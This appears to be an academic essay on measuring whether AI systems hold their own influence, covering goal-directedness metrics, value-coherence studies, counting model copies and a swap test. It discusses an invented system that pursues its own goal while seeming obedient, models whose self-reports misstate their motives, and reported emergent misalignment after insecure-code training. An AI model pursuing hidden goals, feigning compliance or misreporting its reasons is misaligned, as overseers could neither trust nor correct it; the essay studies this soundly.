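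Later work has pursued the question of how to measure goal-directedness more than it has used MEG's formula. Tom Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, later objected with other colleagues that measures like it largely track how capable a system is. A mouse with a poor sense of smell would score badly however much it wanted the cheese. At about the same time as MEG, Xu and Rivera (2024) developed a separate approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, because they found existing definitions too hard to compute outside toy settings. They count a policy as goal-directed if it looks like a good policy for a sparse reward, meaning one given in only a few situations. They fine-tuned a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, in two ways, grading it either on one random token (roughly a word) in each text or on every token. A classifier that read the model's internal activations could distinguish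 the two versions, even on a different set of maths problems. It is doubtful, though, that grading a model on fewer words makes it more goal-directed.

### How much the instructions leave open

Goal-directedness is only one of the features that make a system look like an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe four, each a matter of degree:

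- **Underspecification:** the system can achieve a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of reviewing the research on a subject. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and decides which are relevant. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does all of these steps itself, so its user no longer decides which papers are relevant. Many factory robots also run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, and Chan and colleagues do not attribute agency to them.

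The town's system doesn't need long-term planning, and its impact is indirect because the committee votes on the shortlist. It does have a great deal of underspecification, the feature closest to gap-filling. The two differ slightly, because Chan and colleagues describe a system that receives a goal and has to find the means, whereas the clerk's request for "the best projects" left part of the goal itself open. A system can also fill a gap without pursuing anything, for instance by choosing at random. Underspecification therefore leaves room for a system's own goals but doesn't show that it has any.

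### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate willingness from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Suppose random stacking produces a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would produce 17 cm and the model builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

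The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, so it needed several to be confident. To estimate R*, the researchers also had each model work out the height of one block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by stacking the two blocks that appeared tallest, given errors of that size. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

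Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

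These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The more lasting problem is that the researchers scored the models only on the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. If so, what looks like half-heartedness may be the pursuit of the developer's goal.

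In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what a model does when its instructions don't specify what to do. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. As expected, it did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to depend on accidental features of the layout.

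Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally good, but one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The paper does not report how often the model took that route when there was no key, so the exact effect of the key is unclear. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

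If that is right, a preference from the model's training influenced a choice that its instructions left open. The town's system may have acquired its preference for reach in the same way. But a tendency to move towards keys in a maze is very different from a preference about public money, and may be closer to a distraction than a goal.

The same researchers also trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The classifiers identified about 70% of the squares correctly, but located the model and the goal only roughly. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Many failures therefore seem to have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This evidence is still indirect. The model's choice of moves changed only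 when the researchers altered the activations in every layer at once, so they could not show that the reconstructed grid guided those choices.

### Goals and the people looking for them

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that goals can be described in more or less detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to any goal gives a slightly different goal, and it is very hard to say in general which one a system has.

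They also object that the causal models treat a system as if it were alone. If two mice want the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The town has a similar problem, because applicants who learn what the system favours will start to write about reach.

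They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could identify from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways of implementing the same goal. Comparing separately trained networks is a hard test, however, and the result doesn't rule out finding a goal within a single model that researchers have studied closely. They also argue that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system, since a mouse could search successfully for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

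Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a system fits the model someone has used to describe it. Dennett's followers could accept most of this. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

Whether such a measure can support a claim about who holds influence depends on what the observer chooses. Observers choose which goals to test, but the system's behaviour then determines which goal fits better. Measures of influence already involve choices like this, since Dahl's number also depends on which act and which response one picks. A measure of influence also doesn't need the most precise description of a goal. If "reach" and "reach within the town boundary" would produce the same shortlist in every case the town could face, it makes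 no difference to the canal volunteers which one the system has.

Given this objection, one can claim at most that one goal explains the system's behaviour better than certain named alternatives. An untested goal might fit better still, and a low score for every goal on the list may only mean that the list is missing the right one. A developer that wanted its system to look like a mere conduit could choose the list to produce that result.

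### Borrowed goals and own goals

Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness would not distinguish an AI system that holds influence from one that is a conduit for someone else's. A solicitor who works tirelessly to win a client's case is strongly goal-directed, but the goal is the client's. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes a legal definition of an agent as someone who acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and explains that the agent must act only for the principal's benefit. An AI system that did this perfectly would be the clearest example of a conduit, but it could also get the highest possible score for goal-directedness.

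Suppose an assistant fetches cheese when asked for cheese and olives when asked for olives, and people ask for each half the time. On maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), it scores 0 for the goal of fetching cheese, because that goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the measure can capture such a system's goal-directedness only if the goal can refer to the instruction. For the goal "fetch whatever they asked for", the assistant scores 0.69, the maximum.

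The assistant's goals are borrowed, meaning that it pursues them because a principal wants them and would drop them if the principal wanted something else. A system's own goals are those it pursues whether or not any principal wants them. Training can give a system goals of its own, just as upbringing gives people many of theirs. The requirement that a holder's goals explain the difference it makes should therefore specify that those goals are its own.

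A system can also borrow goals from more than one principal. If the town's system favoured reach because its developer wanted widely visible projects, it would be putting the developer's interests ahead of the town's. As with the Volkswagen software, the influence would belong to people. A goal is the system's own if it leads the system to depart from what its user wants and no other principal wanted the departure.

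### Scoring two goals against each other

One way to look for a goal of the system's own is to score the same behaviour against the user's goal and against a rival goal. Suppose the town has now written "put the neediest residents first" into its instruction, and a tester wants to know whether the system is still pursuing reach. The tester gives it 100 pairs of applications and asks it to choose one from each. In 80 pairs the same project is better for both need and reach, and in the other 20 the two goals conflict. The results below are invented. The scores use the formula from the mouse example, and a score is negative when the system does worse than chance at that goal.

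| Pairs | Choices that fit need | Choices that fit reach | Score for need | Score for reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where the goals agree | 76 | 76 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 20 where they conflict | 6 | 14 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| All 100 | 82 | 90 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Reach predicts the system's choices better than need, the town's own goal, and all of the difference comes from the 20 pairs in which the two goals conflict. Someone who checked only the town's goal would see 82 good choices out of 100 and probably conclude that the system was doing what it was told. The negative sign is needed to tell the goals apart in the 20 conflicting pairs. MEG's original unsigned score would be 0.08 for both goals there, because consistently avoiding need and consistently choosing reach are then the same behaviour.

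Twenty pairs are too few to settle the matter, since a coin toss would favour reach at least 14 times in about 6% of such tests, but a tester can write as many conflicting applications as necessary. It is harder to rule out that the system was trying to serve the neediest and was bad at it. Applications may show how many people a project reaches more clearly than how poor those people are. Using a check based on Everitt and colleagues' method, the tester could ask the system, as a separate task, which of two projects serves needier people. If it usually answers correctly but still shortlists the other project, lack of ability does not explain its choices.

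The clerk's original instruction doesn't give the tester a clear user's goal to score, because "the best projects" could refer to either need or reach. The tester would have to find out what the committee wanted, perhaps by asking its members to choose from the same pairs before they saw the system's choices. If they mostly chose need, the system's preference for reach was not theirs. If they were divided or had never thought about it, they had no goal on this point for the system to follow, so the preference must have come from somewhere else. The tester would still have to find out whether the developer intended the preference and whether it persisted when the wording changed.

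The method fails when the two goals recommend the same acts. In the 80 pairs where need and reach agree, both goals get the same score, so adding more such pairs would not help. In a town where the poorest districts were also the most crowded, ordinary shortlists might never reveal which goal the system was pursuing. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong internal goals could deliberately behave well when that served those goals. Examining the system's internal workings might eventually reveal the difference, but their experiments have not yet established that the information they can read inside a model causes its choices.

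Without such evidence, a tester has to create a situation in which the goals lead to different decisions, either by using artificial applications or by changing what the town asks for. The second method resembles that of *Discovering Agents*, an earlier paper that defines agents by whether they adapt when their environment changes. If the town switched its request from need to reach, a system that had pursued need only because the town asked for it would switch too, and would switch back when the town did. A system that had been pursuing reach all along would behave as before, so it would look obedient until the town asked for need again.

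## Are an AI system's dispositions stable enough to count as its own?

If a tester finds that the town's AI system favoured reach over need in one set of applications, that doesn't yet show that it has a stable disposition to do so.

### Leans and noise

Suppose AI systems in many towns decide a million close calls between a project that reaches more people and one that serves needier people. If they in effect toss a coin each time, they will choose the wider-reaching project about 500,000 times, give or take 500. If they choose it 51% of the time, the total rises to about 510,000, and the increase is twenty times the usual random fluctuation. In one town with 100 close calls a year, the same lean would add only about one such project a year, which nobody could tell from chance.

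More generally, if a system chooses one side with probability ½ + δ, the lean adds nδ wins for that side over n decisions, while the random fluctuation is about √n/2. The lean exceeds this fluctuation once n passes 1/(4δ²), which is 2,500 decisions for a lean of one percentage point. A system that decides by coin toss still changes individual outcomes, possibly including the canal volunteers', but it doesn't push society in any direction.

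An AI system's tendency can be stable even when its individual answers aren't. A system that picks reach 60% of the time will often contradict itself on a rerun, but its tendency is stable if that rate holds in every context. A system will repeat itself almost exactly if the randomness in its word choice is turned off, yet swapping the order of two applications might still reverse its answer. Agreement across reruns is therefore weak evidence of stability by itself, and it matters more whether the tendency survives changes of wording and context. Whether a system's account of its preferences matches its choices is a separate question.

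### Do models have coherent values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the boldest claim for stability, which is that language models have value systems and that these become more coherent as models get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function that would account for all of a model's choices at once, using the formula

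P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two outcomes' utilities into a probability. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are. The formula predicted larger models' choices better. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 25% for random choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

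The researchers put each pair to the models in both orders and averaged the answers, which hides some instability. A model that always picks the first option would appear to choose each one 50% of the time, as if it were indifferent. Averaging is reasonable if the order is random in real use, because the habit then cancels out. But if a town listed applications by date of arrival, the habit would favour early applicants.

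In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), the last of whom is the philosopher whose criterion for AI power requires a system to act towards goals, tested the claim directly. They objected that one can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. So they wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements of the same kind, ranging from least to most desirable. For example, the versions of a statement about press freedom might range from a ban on critical newspapers to full legal protection for them. Each model compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement.

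This held for an average of 59.5% of the seven-version sequences across 16 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on had the highest rate, at 80.1%. The models could usually identify the better version of a statement, choosing it 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. They therefore sometimes preferred A to B, and an improved A to the original A, but B to the improved A.

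Larger models did not consistently do better, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that size helped. Without reasoning, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is hard to interpret, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

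The pass rate understates how stable the models are. One small dip fails a whole sequence, and if the six steps in a sequence were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that each step held about 92% of the time. But the test is lenient toward a model that ignores the differences between versions, because a flat line passes. Opus 4.6's averages were notably flat, which may partly explain its high score. Still, for about 95% of the statements, a version's place in its sequence helped predict choices that the researchers had held back for testing.

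Both studies concern circular preferences, so they conflict, but less than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from a list of mostly unrelated outcomes, whereas Ajayi and colleagues compared similar options, where inconsistent choices are more likely. A system could reliably prefer a project for 500 residents to one for 50 and still choose inconsistently between projects for 300 and 320. It remains unsettled whether coherence rises with model size.

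Stability also depends on the subject. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for statements about life and species but only 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less coherent on subjects where the people who wrote their training data disagreed. If so, models may be least stable on the contested questions that politics is largely about.

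### Changes of context and length

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse in general with the ones they follow in particular situations. A model might agree that language models should avoid gender stereotypes, for example, and then have to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. The researchers wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several concrete scenarios, and measured

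D = |P(principle, given the scenario) − P(principle)|.

D measures how much the scenario changes the model's choice, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete reversal. It averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4.1 reached 1 on one question about risk.

Some of these shifts aren't inconsistencies. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of its scenarios a car would kill two people to save five. Someone could consistently accept the first trade and refuse the second. Another question is what people in general look for in a partner, but in the scenario the model has to choose a partner while playing a character called Peter. The averages therefore overstate the problem, but a clerk who relied on a model's stated principles would still often guess its choices wrong.

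The length of an answer can also affect which values a model appears to prioritize. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave ten small models, the raw and fine-tuned versions of five, 1,360 everyday dilemmas covering 301 values such as honesty and privacy. They inferred each model's priorities once from its short choices and once from the order of its arguments in longer answers. The two rankings correlated only weakly. This could partly reflect the different methods of inference, but the rankings also shifted under the same method when the researchers asked for five arguments instead of ten. Answers with ten and twenty arguments agreed better. Models fine-tuned to be assistants were somewhat more consistent than the raw versions, and models were steadier on everyday dilemmas than on public controversies such as crime and automation. Models of this size from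 2024 are a poor guide to the largest current ones, though the contrast between everyday and public questions fits what Ajayi and colleagues found later.

A disposition can matter a lot even if it holds only in a narrow range of situations, because many uses of AI systems are narrow. Thousands of towns might send an AI system similar applications with similar instructions. A preference for reaching more people that held across those applications would affect all of them, even if it disappeared when someone asked the system to write an essay about fairness. Stability therefore has to be established separately for each disposition and each range of situations. Few published tests cover situations with real consequences.

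### What models report about their own choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, came closest to the town's situation. In one part of their experiment, a model chose between two policies, each with a low, medium or high rating for effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Neither policy was better on everything, and the aim, the best outcome for a community after five years, did not say how to weigh the ratings. The model had to fill that gap. From its choices on 400 problems, the researchers worked out how much weight it gave each rating:

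log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is how far A exceeds B on rating i, and βᵢ is the weight. They did the same for drugs and software, with four small models, each with and without reasoning. The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, so the models were not filling the gap at random.

They were not entirely steady either. The researchers ran each problem twelve times, repeating some runs exactly and changing the order of the ratings or the options in others. Two runs of the same problem gave the same choice 73% of the time. A system that picked its favourite option in each problem about 84% of the time would show the same agreement.

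The models were worse at identifying what drove their choices. The rating they named as most important was the one with the largest calculated effect only 61% of the time, and only some of the mismatches were near ties. In 314 mismatched cases, the researchers removed one rating from the problem to see whether the choice changed. It changed 59% of the time when they removed the rating with the largest calculated effect, and 36% of the time when they removed the rating the model had named.

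Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. However, the model may deny having this preference if asked.

A system can have influence despite this gap. People are often wrong about their own motives, and an official who sincerely denies favouring her home district can still favour it. But because of the gap, the town could not find the preference for reach by asking the system, and a system's assurance that it has no leanings is weak evidence that it has none.

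### What stays the same

A disposition has to belong to something, and it isn't obvious what that is for a language model. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Together they illegally connect him to a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

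There are at least four candidates for the thing that has the disposition:

- the trained weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that every copy shares
- the assistant character that the model normally adopts
- one running copy, meaning the model as it takes part in a single conversation
- the product, including its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts ahead of whatever the user types

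In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that people talk to something close to the running copy. He calls these things "quasi-agents", virtual entities that belong to a conversation. They can't be pieces of hardware, because one chip may handle many conversations while a single conversation moves between data centres. He also doesn't think they are the weights, which are an abstract object and can behave in very different ways depending on the context.

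Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, say the parts of a conversation are connected by information that the model stores about everything earlier and uses to produce each new word. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before it started the line, and this plan shaped the words that led up to the rhyme. If another model took over halfway through, it would have the text but not the plan. Beckmann and Butlin use this to argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting character in a conversation is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also defend such characters against Birch.

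But a disposition that affects society seems unlikely to belong to a single conversation. The town's conversation with its AI system ends when the shortlist is done. If the system also favours reach next year, or in the next town, something common to those conversations must explain it.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest identifying the individual with the machinery in a model that produces a particular character, wherever it is running. They cite a study in which researchers had three models play 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and compared the models' internal activity. In each model, the main difference between the roles was how close they were to the usual helpful assistant. That character is fairly stable, though a long conversation can move the model away from it. In their own small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as a "ghost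 in the machine" and edited the stored record of its earlier replies to make them more assistant-like. The model went back to calling itself a language model all ten times they asked.

Copies of an AI system don't need to remember one another, or even know that the others exist, to favour the same kind of project. Critics can object that separate conversations share no memories, so it is strange to call them one mind. That may be a good objection to a theory of minds, but it has little force against the claim that the copies share dispositions.

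The dispositions could also belong to the product built around the model. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) thinks it misleading to attribute beliefs to a "completely passive entity", such as a bare language model, but less so as one moves to larger systems that act. People who delegate a task such as drawing up a shortlist give it to a product, not to a set of weights. But if the product's leaning comes from its system prompt, a company put it there, and the product is passing on that company's influence.

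For measuring influence, the best rule is probably to attribute a disposition to whatever it stays with when other parts of the system change. If a preference for reach survives a change of product but not a change of weights, it belongs to the weights. If it also disappears whenever the model adopts a different character, it belongs to the assistant character. If it appears only after a particular exchange, it belongs to the running copy that had that exchange.

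### Counting copies

The choice of unit can greatly change the number of holders. Suppose 1,000 towns each draw up 50 shortlists a year, each in a new conversation, using one of two products built on the same model. That makes 50,000 holders a year if each conversation counts as one, two if each product does, and one if the model does.

| Unit | Holders | When it is the right unit |
|---|---|---|
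| Trained weights | 1 | The lean appears whatever character the model adopts |
| Assistant character | 1 | The lean appears only while the model acts as the assistant |
| Product with its system prompt | 2 | The lean depends on how each product sets up the model |
| Running copy | 50,000 | The lean arises within a conversation |

If the copies' influence adds up, the total is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in whether one large holder has it or 50,000 negligible ones share it. That difference would matter to anyone worried about concentrated power. A measure that gave each holder equal weight would depend far more on how holders are counted. If each conversation counted as a holder, a company could multiply the AI share by starting more conversations.

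However, a group's influence isn't always the sum of its members' influence. Suppose a town runs three copies of its system and goes with the majority. If the copies always agree, changing one copy's answer never changes the result, so each copy has no influence when counted separately, yet together the three determine the result. A power index has the same problem with voters who always vote together, because it depends on how often one vote is decisive.

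Copies needn't agree perfectly for this to matter. If n copies judge the same question and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as informative as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a million copies and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. With a correlation of 1, it is a single judge, however many copies are running.

Models from different companies can also share leanings. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, including across model families, and that models' views on 150 American policy proposals clustered closely. They suspect overlapping training data is the cause. A town that switched suppliers to avoid a leaning might therefore find the same one in the new system.

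It seems sensible to count copies with the same weights as one holder, and rival models as several holders with similar leanings. Readers of the same newspaper often vote alike, but we count them separately because each can change their mind alone. Rival companies can likewise change their models independently, whereas a new version of one model changes every copy that uses it. Copies could start to count as separate holders if they ran for months and built up memories that led them to choose differently.

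Arbel and colleagues would prefer the law to create countable units. They propose companies that people own but AI systems run. They expect each company to develop stable goals, which would make it a natural unit to count, because AI managers that shared control with systems that had other goals would risk losing the company's money. This is a prediction about incentives, and nobody has tried the arrangement.

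### The objection from training

Even a disposition that held across every copy of the system and every wording of a prompt might not be the system's own. The developer's training put it there, so perhaps it belongs to the developer. Stability doesn't answer this objection, because a system that only passed on its developer's views would also have to be stable to do so reliably, just as a recorded announcement is the same every day though nobody thinks the recording has a view.

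One reply is that people also get their dispositions from others. Parents may teach their daughter to be thrifty, but when she votes against a tax at forty, we don't credit them with the vote. If people shaped by others were only conduits for other people's influence, nobody would hold any influence.

The comparison between training and upbringing has limits. Children meet teachers, friends and books that their parents didn't choose, and may come to reject what their parents taught. Parents also can't start again if they dislike the result, whereas a developer can retrain its model. The comparison is therefore poor for behaviour that the developer checked and approved, and better for behaviour that it never thought about.

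Philosophers who write about free will have invented cases that are closer to training. In one by Alfred Mele, the goddess Diana, who can foresee everything that follows from her actions, creates a human embryo because she wants a certain deed done thirty years later. The embryo grows into a man called Ernie, who has an ordinary life, thinks the matter over and does the deed for reasons of his own. In a case by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and commits a murder. Pereboom thinks the man isn't responsible, and that he doesn't differ in any important way from people whose characters have ordinary causes beyond their control. Others think someone like Ernie can be responsible however he came to exist.

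That dispute is about responsibility, and it is easier to say who has influence. Diana clearly has influence over Ernie's deed, because she chose the embryo to bring it about and would have made a different one if she had wanted something else. But suppose she had planned less perfectly, and Ernie also grew up with a fondness for canals that she never considered. She would have caused the fondness without intending it, and if he later voted to restore a canal, the influence would not be hers.

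As an experiment, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the values of a citizen assembly, a group of citizens who deliberate on a contested issue. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations outside the training. They intended this change, so if anyone used the model to make decisions, the influence would belong to the researchers, or perhaps to the assembly they deferred to.

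It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones. Beckmann and Butlin describe an even clearer case of a model developing a character that researchers did not choose. A researcher was training a model to write insecure computer code for an unrelated experiment when he happened to ask it about its own values, and it claimed to be misaligned. Later tests showed that such training could make a model express hostility to humanity and recommend violence in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. Arbel and colleagues argue that such unchosen traits are normal, because a system's goals emerge from training data, later adjustments, prompts and memories that "no human fully controls or observes".

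A developer may deserve blame for not looking for such leans, but it can't use a lean to get anything without knowing the lean's direction.

Leans that a developer discovers and leaves alone fall between these cases. Once the developer knows about a lean and could remove it, keeping it is a decision, and the outcomes depend on that decision too. Telling a developer about a lean could therefore move influence from the system to the developer, even if the system's behavior stayed the same. We would say the same of a minister who learns what her officials have been doing and lets them continue.

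To sort leanings in this way, an investigator would need the developer's written principles, training data and test results, which show what the developer wanted and knew. A missing record would be weaker evidence, because a developer that deliberately trained its model to favour its own products would have good reason not to write that down.

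## How much of an outcome depends on the AI system rather than on its instructions?

The town's AI system could have a stable preference for reach that no principal chose and still have no influence, if the committee would have funded the same projects anyway. The relevant measure is counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much one thing would have changed if another had been different. To use it, we have to specify which thing changes and which one responds. A tester can change the world and watch the system to find out whether it is pursuing a goal, or change the system and watch the outcome to find out whether it has influence. The two tests can give different results, since an adviser whom everyone ignores may respond to every new fact without affecting anything, and a lottery can change who gets the money without responding to anything.

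### How the system responds to the world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices uses only a system's actual behaviour, so Kenton and colleagues think it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

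In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left. The researcher then changes the set-up and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that is an agent starts going left. If instead the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, an agent also goes left, to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would not adapt to either change.

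The method can also distinguish an end from a means, which maximum entropy goal-directedness could not. Suppose the researcher breaks the link between where the mouse stands and whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position was only a means. The cheese is an end if the mouse keeps adapting to changes in how it can get the cheese, even when the cheese leads to nothing further.

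The clerk could try something similar in the town hall by telling the system that this year the committee will fund only the projects left off the list. A system pursuing reach would leave off the projects that reach the most people, whereas one that ranked applications by habit would produce the same list as before. That result would not be conclusive, though, because the system might have misunderstood the clerk or ignored such an odd remark.

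Some things adapt only through the people who make them. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error in training, because the finished system is frozen and only retraining would change its policy. This conclusion favours pass-through accounting, since the part that adapts includes the developer. Language models are a harder case because, although their weights are frozen too, a model can adapt to what it reads in a prompt, so it might pass the clerk's test without retraining.

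The test can also expose influence that looks accidental. Recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from data on past users' behaviour. If so, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system would still adapt to its own effect on people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign of goal-directed influence.

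The results depend on what the investigator includes in the causal diagram. If the clerk rewrites the instruction whenever the committee complains, but the diagram includes the shortlist and omits the clerk, the shortlist will seem to adapt by itself and the method will classify it as a decision. The method also treats a person and a robot that share the same goal as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error to fix, but it is close to what pass-through accounting assumes about a perfectly loyal assistant. MacDermott and colleagues add that the same causal model can be drawn with or without the extra variables that describe how its parts work, and that the method finds an agent in only one version. They also describe the method as theoretical rather than usable in practice.

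### The swap test

The swap test measures how much an outcome depends on the AI system. A tester replaces either the system or its instructions, keeps the other fixed, and sees how much the outcome changes.

Suppose the town's shortlist has ten places. The tester reruns the system unchanged, then with another company's model, then with the original model and an instruction that a clerk in another town wrote for the same purpose, and finally with both changes. The invented results below are averages over many such comparisons.

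| What the tester replaces | Share of the list that changes | Net of the rerun rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain rerun) | 10% | 0 points |
| The model | 30% | 20 points |
| The instruction | 50% | 40 points |
| Both | 80% | 70 points |

The separate effects of the model and the instruction add up to 60 points, but replacing both at once changes the list by 70. This can happen when the models differ more in how they interpret one instruction than another. Perhaps the other clerk asked for projects "with strong local support", which one model takes to mean many users and the other many letters from neighbours.

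The usual way to divide the extra 10 points between the model and the instruction is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. It averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could change. If the model changes first, it adds 20 points and the instruction then adds 50. If the instruction changes first, it adds 40 and the model then adds 30. The model's average is 25 points and the instruction's is 45, so the model accounts for about 36% of the 70-point change.

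With more factors, such as the order of the applications, there are more orders to average over. The general formula for factor *i* out of *n* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)],

where S is any set of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the effect of changing everything in S at once. With two factors this splits any extra effect equally between them. That is a convention. It would be just as accurate to report that 20 points depend on the model, 40 on the instruction and 10 on the combination.

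Subtracting the rerun rate is a simplification, because a rerun would have changed some of the same places as the new model. If chance alters each place 10% of the time whatever else happens, the model's separate effect is (30 − 10)/0.9, or about 22 points. This correction raises the other figures by the same proportion, so the model's share remains 36%.

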